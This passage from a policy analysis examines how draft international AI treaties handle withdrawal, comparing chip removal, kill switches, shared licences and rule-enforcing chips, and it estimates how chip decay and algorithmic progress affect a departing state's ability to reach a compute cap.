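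He considers this a second-best option for the allies and doubts that those in East Asia could risk losing American protection. Britain or France might offer to defend them instead, but he doubts that too. Without Taiwan and South Korea, Europe would have ASML's machines, including the only ones for EUV lithography, but would lack the factories and memory needed to make AI chips.

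## Draft AI treaties that remove chips from a state that leaves

If a supplier stops deliveries, a departing state still keeps the chips it already owns. Two draft treaties would take those chips away. Both are meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. They are based on the view that a state that left with its data centres intact would endanger everyone else.

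### What a departing state would hand over

One draft treaty accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. Like the NPT, the draft lets a party leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk, but Article XV requires 12 months' notice instead of three. During that year, the state must help the treaty's agency, the ISIA, certify that it will be unable to train or run dangerous AI systems after it leaves. It must either move its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines to agency-approved custody abroad or permanently disable them. After the state leaves, other states may still take "protective actions" against it if credible evidence shows that it is working towards superintelligence.

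*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same wording. Scher and colleagues thank Soares for comments, so the two drafts are best read as one proposal. The main difference is that in their draft, a technical body and the members of an Executive Council supervise the removal. The council would at first consist only of the United States and China.

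Their draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The duty to hand over hardware applies to any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the cap. The 35,000 chips that the United States let G42 buy in 2025 would reach it in about eight hours. A model trained at the cap would not be especially dangerous, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computing. But a state with 35,000 chips could keep training past the cap, so a notice period would give no protection after it ended unless the chips were removed.

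Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires a departing state to give 90 days' notice. They hope that a state that gives up its hardware will not have to face protective actions, which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes.

The withdrawal articles have two gaps that a state could use for bargaining. They set no timetable for removing chips within the year, so a state could keep its chips until the last few weeks while it negotiated, much as the United States negotiated with the postal union. They also do not cover a withdrawal notice that a state suspends and later revives. North Korea left the NPT this way with one day's warning, and a state that did the same here could leave before inspectors had removed any chips.

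Replying to a reader online, one of the drafters argued that few states would want to leave. He imagined world leaders who already feared superintelligence and therefore kept chips from outsiders. In that scenario, member states could keep running existing AI models, while a state outside the agreement would get no chips or risk having others disrupt its work. He also said that withdrawal terms were outside his expertise and that he had little confidence in these.

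His argument is strongest for a state that imports its chips and mainly wants to use existing models. It is weaker for a leading state that already has the hardware, especially if a new government no longer shares the fear that led its predecessor to sign.

### Why the drafters worry more about factories

Under the draft treaty in If Anyone Builds It, members could normally expect approval to buy AI chips from one another, but not to buy the machines that make them. The book explains that chips last only a few years, whereas a factory can keep producing them for much longer. The drafters particularly worry that a state might join, build up its own chip supply chain and then leave.

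The example in the first section shows why. The heavy importer would gain 10 by leaving but lose 12, including 6 from a cut-off that was sure to happen, so its threat to leave was a bluff. If it could buy enough machinery as a member to reduce that 6 to 1, its total loss would fall to 7, and its threat would become believable without its having broken any rule.

Restricting sales of chipmaking machines does little to limit states that already have chip factories, such as Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and China, which has about 300 ASML machines. The rule would mostly affect newcomers, who could reasonably complain that the treaty kept them dependent on states that already make chips.

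The draft treaty would also stop members from selling chips or machines to outsiders. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member countries, although the drafters suggest that members could end this too. As the text stands, a state that left could keep running many of its ordinary AI services on rented chips. It would mainly lose the ability to train large models, which matters little to a government that never planned to train them.

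### Four months' notice and no removal

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes more pessimistically that the NATO countries and China have signed a compute cap, some weaker states have not, and no member can switch off another's chips. The great powers would then lose little materially by breaking the agreement, and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Judging by Schmidt's estimate, concern for reputation is a weak restraint.

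Finke recommends four months' notice so that members can leave in time to stay ahead of a non-member that is catching up. He imagines a state that has been well behind but obtains enough chips to train a model at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest planned construction time for a data centre of about a gigawatt is 12 months, but one developer has completed a leading data centre in around four, so he uses the shorter figure. Four months is at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a set of 86 international agreements, so most of them require longer notice.

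Finke uses the notice period to limit how long a member must hold back while an outsider catches up, whereas Scher and colleagues use it to give the remaining members time to disarm the one that is leaving. If a member in Finke's scenario had signed Scher and colleagues' agreement instead, it might see the outsider finish its data centre in month four and still have eight months to wait, with fewer chips every month. Scher and colleagues would reply that the members should stop the outsider from getting the chips, or disable its data centre, so that nobody needs to race it. Finke accepts that his figure depends on the members being unable to prevent or predict the outsider's growth.

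A four-month notice period is less suitable when the state that leaves is a leader. The United States would not need to build anything before resuming work, and China could do little in that time to make up for its shortage of chips. But if the notice period were longer and no chips were removed, Gan's figures suggest that a follower that secretly resumed work late in a pause could catch up with the leader before the notice ran out.

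Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing the most capable AI. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states generally cannot leave a treaty that has no such clause unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. Leaving would then be unlawful, but a great power could still do it if it risked only damage to its reputation.

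Finke's draft agreement would end after five years unless the parties agreed on conditions for relaxing the cap or extended the talks by two years. A dissatisfied state could therefore threaten not to renew it instead of threatening to withdraw. That threat would be easier to believe because refusing to renew breaks no promise.

### Chips that other members can switch off

Scher and colleagues mention three tougher options that they left out of their draft treaty. The United States and China could put kill switches in each other's clusters. Manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several states keep renewing a licence. Or members could place important data centres in third countries, which could seize or destroy the equipment if its owner left the treaty.

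A shared licence would be much easier to enforce than removal, because the other members would only have to stop renewing it. Unlike a supplier that cuts off a customer, they would also lose no sales. This would put q close to 1 for any state whose chips all had the locks.

In *Part III* of a series on controlling AI through hardware, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that these mutual vetoes would help states that are falling behind. Such a state could withhold licences until the leader slowed down or shared its technology, so it would no longer need to threaten to leave. If the leader threatened to leave, the lagging state could threaten to stop the leader's chips.

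However, the departing state would also hold keys. If the United States left and China stopped American chips, Washington could stop Chinese ones. American companies would have far more to lose, since they own about nine times as much compute as Chinese companies. But any government planning to leave would first look for a way to bypass the locks on its own chips. If it succeeded, it could disable its rival's chips while its own kept working.

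Governments might also use the keys as leverage in unrelated disputes. China restricted rare earth exports in response to American tariffs, and a similar dispute could lead one side to withhold chip licences. Aarne and Petrie propose letting a majority of the key-holding states extend the current software when the states cannot agree on an update, so that no single state can force concessions from the rest by refusing to sign. This cannot work with only two key-holders. If both must sign, either can still shut down all the chips, and if one signature is enough, a state that wants to leave can keep approving its own chips.

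### Chips that enforce the rules themselves

Aarne and Petrie also consider chips that would block uses that break the treaty. A second processor beside the AI chip would monitor its activity and could, for example, block a training run above the cap unless the model had passed certain safety tests. A sealed case would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. The rules could change only if every state in a small group of major states cryptographically signed the new version. Each version would expire after perhaps three months, so that owners could not keep using the chips under old rules.

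If a state announced that it was leaving, its existing chips would still be restricted by the treaty's rules. It could gradually escape those restrictions by making chips without the second processor, but no state can yet produce the most advanced chips on its own. An open exit would therefore do less immediate harm to the other states, which lowers L.

Secret cheating is a different matter. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two powers in which staying in the agreement is worth 1 to each. If one defects, both race. Let v be the value of winning, c the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and r the chance that the first to defect wins. Losing and catastrophe both count as zero. A power will stay if

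v × (1 − c) × r < 1

If success after defecting is worth 1.5 times as much as staying in the treaty (v = 1.5) and the risk of catastrophe is 0.1 (c = 0.1), defecting is better than staying only if the state's chance of success, r, is above 0.74. A leading state might well think its chance was 0.8. Defecting would then be worth 1.08 times as much as staying, so it would defect. If it also thought the risk of catastrophe was 0.2, defecting would be worth 0.96 times as much as staying, and it would stay.

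The value of r depends on how quickly the other side can respond to cheating. If inspectors verify compliance but the chips themselves are unrestricted, the other power can start racing as soon as cheating is detected, and r stays close to 0.5. If the chips enforce the rules, a state that has secretly found a way round them gets a head start while its rival's chips are still restricted, so r is higher. Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based on inspection would probably be more stable, though if it collapsed, both sides would have all their computing power available for an especially fast race.

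Treaty designers face a trade-off because rule-enforcing chips protect better against a state that openly leaves, while fast inspections with unrestricted chips protect better against a state that cheats first without announcing it. Under an inspection-only agreement, the United States would gain more than China from leaving openly because it has most of the chips.

The model probably makes agreements look somewhat safer than they are because, as Aarne and Petrie admit, it treats losing to a rival as no better than a catastrophe. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of zero, defecting would be the better choice once r exceeded about 0.68.

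The technology is also unfinished. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought developers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips, but that most ways of verifying an AI agreement needed years of research. Washington and Beijing would also have to trust the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side could supply its own processor, with the chip locking if the two disagreed. A state that left could still use old chips until they wore out or had the device added.

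### The right to reclaim nuclear exports

The closest nuclear precedent for taking back hardware is Resolution 1887 (UN Security Council, 2009). The White House said at the time that the resolution included new provisions to deter states from leaving the NPT.

The resolution supports a supplier's right to demand the return of its nuclear exports if the buyer leaves the NPT or the IAEA finds it in breach. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Arms Resolution Passed at UN Summit*, this right should also cover plutonium and enriched uranium that the buyer produced with imported material or technology. The Council urged suppliers to require that inspections of their exports continue even if the buyer ends its agreements with the IAEA. It also promised to take up any withdrawal from the NPT "without delay" and affirmed that a state that leaves is still responsible for its earlier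 violations.

This is much more modest than the draft AI treaties. Suppliers would have to put the right in their contracts, and each could decide whether to use it. It hasn't been tested on a state that left, since North Korea's exit came six years earlier. It would also have done little against North Korea, which had built its main reactor itself.

The idea might work better for chips that a Gulf state bought from the United States. Washington could make a return clause a condition of the sale, and American companies already run or use many of the data centres. But a model trained on imported chips would be the AI counterpart to plutonium made with imported technology, and the buyer could hand over one copy of the model and keep another. A supplier's right to reclaim exports also could not be used to remove Huawei's chips from China or Nvidia's from the United States.

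### Who would disarm the United States or China

Suppose the United States gave notice under Scher and colleagues' agreement and then refused to give up its chips. Its data centres would still be on American soil, because the agreement lets large ones stay where they are under monitoring. The Executive Council must approve, by consensus, whoever takes control of the hardware. The withdrawal article does not take away a departing state's seat on the Council during the notice year, so the United States could block the approval needed to transfer control of its chips. It could also veto a special inspection of a suspected secret site.

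The draft lets any party, including China, take protective action on credible evidence without the Council's permission, though the Council reviews the action afterwards. Except in an emergency, China should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto. Sabotage and military strikes would come next. Members promise not to retaliate against justified protective actions, but a state that had left would no longer be a member.

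Scher and colleagues cite several precedents for using force: the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges around 2010, the bombing of Iran in 2025 and the American-led strikes on Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. When North Korea tested a nuclear weapon, the Security Council responded with sanctions, but Scher and colleagues concede that these did not stop its programme. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so either would take an enormous risk by bombing a data centre in the other.

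This doubt can make a threat to leave believable under the first section's formula. Suppose a state would lose 9 from the removal of its installed chips and the end of future supplies, with the other values unchanged (a gain of 10 from leaving, 4 from staying and 2 in other punishments). If removal is certain, the state would lose 15 by leaving, more than the 10 it would gain, so its threat is a bluff. The threat becomes believable if the chance of removal falls below 4/9, or about 0.44. The chance might be well above that for a small importer under American pressure, but it is probably far below for the United States or China.

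The designs differ in how much the other members would have to do.

| Design | What happens to a departing state's chips | What the others must do |
|---|---|---|
| Removal under the two drafts | They leave the country or stop working for good | Supervise the removal, and use force if the state refuses |
| Finke's agreement | The state keeps them | Nothing, though they may trust it less |
| Kill switches | They stop working for good | Send the command |
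| Shared licences | They stop when the licence expires | Refuse to renew it |
| Data centres in third countries | The host seizes or destroys them | Persuade the host to act |
| Rule-enforcing chips | They keep working within the treaty's limits | Refuse to sign looser rules |

Licences and rule-enforcing chips are the most promising options against a great power, because the other members can enforce the terms by withholding a signature. But the United States and China would first each have to let the other help control its most important computers, and neither has yet agreed even to a limit on its models. Hosting chips in a third country would also be difficult, because a host that relied on American protection could hardly seize American chips.

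The removal clause could still help other states judge what a departing great power intends. If the United States gave notice and began shipping chips abroad, China would have some reason to think that the United States did not intend to race. If the United States refused to admit inspectors in the first month, China would know that it had up to 11 months to prepare or make an offer. This would require a monthly schedule for removal, which neither withdrawal article includes.

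### Special exit penalties for powerful members

A removal clause that works against the UAE but not against the United States would weaken exit threats from the states that can least harm a compute cap. It would also reverse the usual purpose of withdrawal clauses. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans argue in *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* that powerful founders accept such clauses to persuade weaker states to join. When governments planned the International Monetary Fund in 1944, for example, smaller countries feared that the large ones would outvote them. An adviser to the US State Department noted that the smaller countries' right to leave would restrain those with more votes.

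Their study of founding treaties found that states use exit clauses and vetoes as substitutes. Exit clauses appear in 41 per cent of organisations that decide unanimously, 57 per cent of those that use majority voting with one vote per state, and 77 per cent of those that give some members more votes than others. By that reasoning, the United States and China would have the least need for an easy exit from Scher and colleagues' agreement, because each has a veto on the Council. The other members have no veto and would have a greater need for the right to leave, but they are the ones whose chips the Council could realistically take.

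Daßler and colleagues propose special penalties for powerful members that leave, to discourage them from leaving or at least reduce the effect on the organisation. In return, declining and rising powers might receive privileges such as special vetoes. Scher and colleagues already offer Council members such privileges, so a tougher exit rule for those members would be reasonable in return.

Daßler and colleagues do not say what the penalties should be. A penalty on the United States would have to work without American cooperation, so it could not be a fine that Washington could refuse to pay. Instead, each Council member could deposit money or other assets abroad when it joined and lose them if it left. In the first section's example, a state that buys little abroad gains 3 by leaving, so a certain loss of more than 3 would keep it in. If the holder were only 50% likely to dare to keep the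 deposit, the deposit would have to be worth more than 6.

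## Chips and enriched uranium after a supplier cuts a state off

If the other members can't or won't remove a departing state's chips, the state keeps them but gets no new ones. How much losing new supplies weakens its threat to leave depends on how long the old chips stay useful. Decay hardly matters to a state with a stock of bomb material, because half of any plutonium-239 takes about 24,000 years to decay, and half of any uranium-235 takes about 700 million. AI chips fail or become outdated within years, although a model trained on them lasts as long as somebody keeps a copy.

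| | Enriched uranium or plutonium | AI chips | A trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful life | Decades at least | Roughly three to nine years | No limit, though newer models may overtake it |
| Ease of hiding | A bomb's worth fits in a car | Hard above about 10,000 H100s, much easier below | Very easy, since it is a computer file |
| Need for continued supply | None for the stock itself | Spare parts and replacements | Only chips to run it on |
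| Can the supplier disable it? | No | Rented chips at once; delivered chips only if they have built-in locks | Not if the state holds the file |
| Is one success enough? | No, each bomb uses up more material | Yes, if one training run produces the model | Yes, copies cost almost nothing |

North Korea could leave the nuclear treaty with plutonium that no supplier could take back, but it needed several more kilograms for each additional bomb. A state that has trained an AI model, by contrast, can copy it any number of times. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that the most capable models may take 10,000 to 100,000 AI chips to train but only a few to run, and that the largest openly published models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A supplier that cuts a state off after training is therefore too late to stop it from using the model. The state's remaining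 chips limit how many copies it can run at once, but it could publish the model or sell it to somebody with more chips.

### How long AI chips last

Many estimates of chip life come from people with money at stake. SpaceDaily reports that the investor Michael Burry, who accuses technology companies of understating how fast their chips lose value, estimates two or three years, while Nvidia has defended four to six. In October 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said eight years or more, according to the Russian-language report *Nvidia* (2026). The popular claim of "three years at most" is poorly sourced. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traces it to a screenshot of an interview with an anonymous Google engineer, probably arranged by a company that pays insiders to answer questions.

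The best data on chip failure come from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran 18,688 graphics processors from 2012 to 2019. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that a stock of chips shrinks by about 30 per cent a year, based on a study which found that Titan's processors lasted 2.8 years on average before failing. Goedecke found that over 95 per cent of processors in the best-cooled part of the same machine survived three years. After six years, over 90 per cent had survived in the coolest positions and over 60 per cent in the hottest. Cooling explains some of the difference from the 2.8-year average. That average may also count only the processors that failed, which would make it too low. A more recent study by Meta found that 9 per cent of the chips that trained its Llama model failed in a year.

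Companies often retire chips that still work. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* explains that a data centre with a limited power supply may earn more by using its electricity for newer chips, which do more work per watt. A state that has been cut off has no newer chips to install, so it would run the old ones until they broke.

Old chips can be worth running for a long time. CoreWeave, an American cloud company, has rented out some of Nvidia's A100 chips until 2029, nine years after that model's launch, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. Older chips remain useful partly because the newest racks need about six times as much power and cooling as older buildings can supply. The contract does not show how many other A100s have failed.

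A reasonable guess is that a state that can't get spare parts or help from the manufacturer would lose a fifth of its chips each year, which is between Meta's 9 per cent and the 30 per cent in *GATE*. At that rate it would have about a third of them left after five years.

### How quickly models need less compute

Better training methods and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Researchers call this algorithmic progress. If the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 900 chips to train today will take 300 in a year and 100 in two years. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by these gains.

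Nobody knows well how fast the compute needed for a fixed performance falls. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that it halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is about 2.7-fold a year, which most people round to three. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put the rate at sixfold a year, with results from twofold to fiftyfold for different families of models.

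*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a higher estimate still. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting the development of advanced AI. For each of several capability levels, the author tracked the least compute any model had used to reach that level and measured how fast it fell between 2023 and 2025. Combining the levels one way gave a 16-fold fall per year, and another way gave about 60-fold. After weighing other studies, the author settled on 20-fold, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 200.

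The results for single levels ranged from about twofold a year to about 30,000-fold. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic said that this spread showed the method was unreliable, and that developers increasingly tune their models to do well on the tests. The critic also argued that two models that had used unusually large amounts of compute had inflated the higher figure, but withdrew that point when the author removed them and the figure fell only to 44-fold. The critic still thought threefold was too low, and predicted that the compute needed for one particular test score would fall about 13-fold within a year.

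Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* surveys these estimates and gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50, but calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

### Reaching the cap without new chips

Suppose a state leaves an AI treaty with a tenth of the compute it would need to train, in three months, a model as capable as the cap then allows. It loses a fifth of its chips each year, and algorithmic progress continues at threefold a year. Its effective compute grows by

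0.8 × 3 = 2.4 times a year

and has to grow tenfold, which takes ln 10 ÷ ln 2.4 = 2.6 years. By then the state has only 56 per cent of its chips, but each is worth 18 times as much as before because of better methods.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Growth of effective compute | Years to reach the capped level | Where the gain comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | Never | Assumption |
| 2-fold | 1.6 | 4.9 | Low end of Epoch AI's range |
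| 3-fold | 2.4 | 2.6 | Ho and colleagues |
| 6-fold | 4.8 | 1.5 | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* |
| 10-fold | 8 | 1.1 | Epoch AI's best guess |
| 20-fold | 16 | 0.8 | MIRI's overall estimate |

Chip life affects the arrival time less than algorithmic progress does. With threefold algorithmic progress, a state that lost 9 per cent of its chips a year would arrive after 2.3 years, and one that lost 30 per cent would arrive after 3.1. Across the estimates of algorithmic progress, the arrival time varies by more than four years.

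The "never" in the first row depends on the three-month limit. A cap counts total operations, so a state with no algorithmic gains could still reach the capped level by extending a single training run to about 3.7 years. Developers rarely train for that long, because better methods would overtake the run before it finished.

China would do better than the state in the example. By the highest estimate cited earlier, Huawei's 2026 output would roughly replace a fifth of China's stock. At threefold progress, a state whose stock held steady would arrive after 2.1 years.

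### Whether old chips would see the same gains

These times assume that algorithms improve as quickly for a state whose stock of chips is shrinking as they did for developers whose compute was growing. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues give reason to doubt this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. By one estimate, algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they tested the main innovations of those years in small models, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations described in the literature added less than another factor of ten, for a total gain of less than a hundredfold.

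Much of the missing gain seems to come from methods that help more as compute grows. The main example is the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to the transformers behind today's language models. Epoch AI reports that in these experiments a transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A developer who adds compute every year gets more of this advantage without inventing anything, which a cut-off state cannot do.

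*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* puts the part of the measured gain that does not depend on scale at only about 2.6-fold over the whole period, or 9 per cent a year. The state in the example needs gains of at least 25 per cent a year to make up for its broken chips. At 9 per cent, its effective compute would shrink by 13 per cent a year and fall further below the cap.

That estimate is probably too pessimistic for the state. The experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations, a millionth of the lowest cap in the draft treaties, and they left out the later stages of training, where developers have recently made large gains. Epoch AI also compares two OpenAI models that took about the same compute to train, GPT-3 and the much newer gpt-oss-20b. The newer model scores far higher on a standard test of knowledge, which implies two- to fivefold progress a year with no growth in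 compute. At those rates, the state would need between 1.7 and 4.9 years.

Some of the newer model's advantage may come from distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's output. In an early case, a distilled model kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities using 3 per cent of the training compute. A cut-off state could do the same with other countries' models if it had access to them. This would help it reach the capped level, where members have already built models it can copy. Beyond the cap it would have no model to copy, so it would probably advance more slowly.

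### A fixed cap and an open race

If there were no cap and the leading developers kept expanding, the cut-off state would fall further behind each year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that the compute used to train the most capable language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. With threefold algorithmic progress a year, the leaders' effective compute would grow 15-fold annually, while the cut-off state's would grow 2.4-fold. The state would start with a tenth of the leaders' effective compute and have 1.6 per cent after one year and about 0.26 per cent after two. When it reached the old cap, after 2.6 years, the leaders would have about 1,200 times that much.

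The state's share falls by 84 per cent a year however fast algorithms improve, because the leaders would use the better algorithms too. Fivefold growth may not last, since training costs have been rising 3.5-fold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates more cautiously that better chips, more spending and better algorithms together raise effective compute about tenfold a year. On that estimate, the state would still have less than 1 per cent of the leaders' effective compute after two years.

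Dependence on suppliers therefore weakens a threat to leave much more in a race than under a fixed cap, because a cut-off only delays the state under the cap but puts it out of contention in a race. In the first section's invented numbers, leaving beats staying by 4 before counting supplies. If a cut-off is certain and each year of delay lowers the state's payoff by 1, the state loses 2.6 under a fixed cap, and its threat is credible. If algorithms improve only twofold a year, it loses 4.9 and the threat is not credible. In a race it might lose 8, so the threat would not be credible there either.

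Which of these a departing state faces depends on what the other members do after it leaves. If they keep to the cap, the target it has to reach stays fixed. If they race, it gains almost nothing by leaving, but the treaty is destroyed. A promise to lift the cap as soon as anyone left would deter dependent states that wanted to compete, but it would also let even the smallest member end the whole agreement by leaving.

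The promise would not deter a state that wanted a particular capability and did not care about its rank. If a model at some level could help design a biological weapon, a state that wanted the weapon would reach that level in 2.6 years however far ahead the leaders were. Its exit would harm other states about as much either way.

### Lowering the cap or restricting research

If the cap stayed at the same number of operations, models trained under it would still become more capable. With threefold annual progress, members could each year train models that would have needed three times as much compute the year before. To keep a dangerous capability out of reach, they would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year. After 2.6 years it would be an eighteenth of its original level, which is what the departed state's remaining chips could manage. If the members left the cap alone, the departed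 state would stay behind them, but the members' own models would pass the level of capability that the cap was meant to prevent.

More states could also break a lower cap. The four draft agreements that limit training set the cap between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). Suppose a state had the chips that the United States let G42 buy in 2025, and a fifth of those still working failed each year. After ten years, the remainder could still do nearly three times as many operations in 90 days as a cap of 10²⁵ would allow, so the threat of a cut-off would mean little to that state. Under a cap of 10²⁷, the same state would start with only about a quarter of the computing capacity it needed to reach the cap in 90 days, and losing its supplier would matter.

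Restricting research works in the opposite direction, and it is far more effective against a state whose chips are wearing out. If restrictions cut algorithmic progress from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, the state in the example would need 12.6 years instead of 2.6, because most of the remaining gain would go to making up for broken chips. At 1.25-fold a year, all of the gain would go to this, and the state would make no progress.

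Members can enforce such restrictions only at home. Barnett suggests tracking researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work, but notes that this would work less well if researchers moved to countries that refused to cooperate. A state that had just left the treaty would be an obvious destination. Members could still deny that state newly published methods and new models to copy, which would hurt a small importer with few researchers more than it would hurt China. Barnett adds that limits on human researchers would be much less useful if AI systems could do research.

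*If Anyone Builds It* mentions banning the manufacture of all new AI chips as a more drastic fallback if nobody can monitor chip production or stop smuggling. Every member's chips would then wear out without replacement, as a cut-off state's would. Since members would receive no new chips either, the threat of a cut-off would no longer help keep a state in the treaty.

### When the chips are few enough to hide

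The draft treaties would remove only the clusters that inspectors know about, so a state planning to leave has reason to hide some chips before it gives notice. As algorithms improve, it needs to hide fewer. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, say a policy reaches its "enforcement breaking point" when a violation takes so little compute that the policy stops working.

Enforcement can be divided into three tasks: stopping the misuse of monitored chips, keeping new chips from going to unmonitored sites, and finding chips that are already hidden. As the compute needed for a violation falls, the third task fails first. The first two remain fairly workable because inspectors can cut the power to a monitored site of any size, and so few companies make AI chips that governments could track every new one or halt production.

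A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusually large for the building. One automatic classifier of satellite images found every data centre in its sample above that size and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the kind of chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could find most sites down to about 10,000 H100s if nobody tried to hide them, but could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if somebody did.

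Their figures show how much the choice of cap matters. The middle column assumes a 90-day run at 40 per cent of the chips' rated speed.

| Cap (operations) | H100s needed to reach it | Could a state hide them? |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | About 325 | Yes, in an ordinary building |
| 10²⁵ | About 3,250 | Probably |
| 10²⁷ | About 325,000 | Very unlikely |

A high cap on chips does not stay safe for long, because better algorithms reduce the number of chips a dangerous capability requires. If a capability takes 325,000 H100s today, it will take 10,000 in about 3.2 years if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, or in 1.5 years if they become ten times as efficient each year.

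The limit of 10,000 rests on a single open study, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, and intelligence agencies may do better. Records also help, since Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace most of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. They ignore consumer graphics cards and do not discuss what should happen after a violation is discovered. The second omission matters most for a state that leaves openly, because other states may know where its chips are and still be unwilling to act against them.

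### How long governments could still restrain AI

Barnett, who works at MIRI, asks how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use that ability. Chips might spread too widely to track. Training methods might improve until small clusters were enough, or developers might learn to spread one large run across many small sites. Somebody might train a catastrophically dangerous model. Or restraint might become politically impossible, for instance because economies depended on AI or major powers refused inspections.

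He rates these changes by how easily governments could reverse them. A government that refused to admit inspectors could later let them in, but it would be hard to regain control of hidden or scattered chips. Better algorithms and dangerous models would be almost impossible to undo, because nobody can prove to a rival that every copy of a model is gone, and ordinary training already leaves many copies on many chips.

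Barnett sets no deadline for governments to act. He argues that they should act early because nobody can measure when they will pass a point of no return. This argument is weak because it would have applied equally well five years ago and will still apply in five years. If Gundlach and colleagues are also right that much algorithmic progress depends on growing compute, small clusters will become dangerous more slowly than Barnett's range of 3- to 60-fold a year suggests. His case for tracking chips is stronger because it does not depend on that rate, and a chip is much easier to follow from the factory than to find later.

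A supplier's power to keep a state in a treaty also weakens over time. Each year of algorithmic progress lets the state do more with the chips it already has, so a cut-off would delay it less. Barnett would slow this loss of leverage by keeping the number of chipmakers small and encouraging small buyers to rent compute instead of owning chips. American chip sales to state-backed Gulf companies partly conflict with this approach, since the buyers own the chips.

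He also wants new chips to work only while their location can be verified, which would give suppliers some control over hardware they have already delivered. In April 2026, according to Chatham House, Congress was considering a milder version, the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify that their chips remain in authorised places. But Barnett says on-chip monitoring must advance beyond prototypes before it can withstand an attack by a government, and the chips states are buying now will be useful for years.
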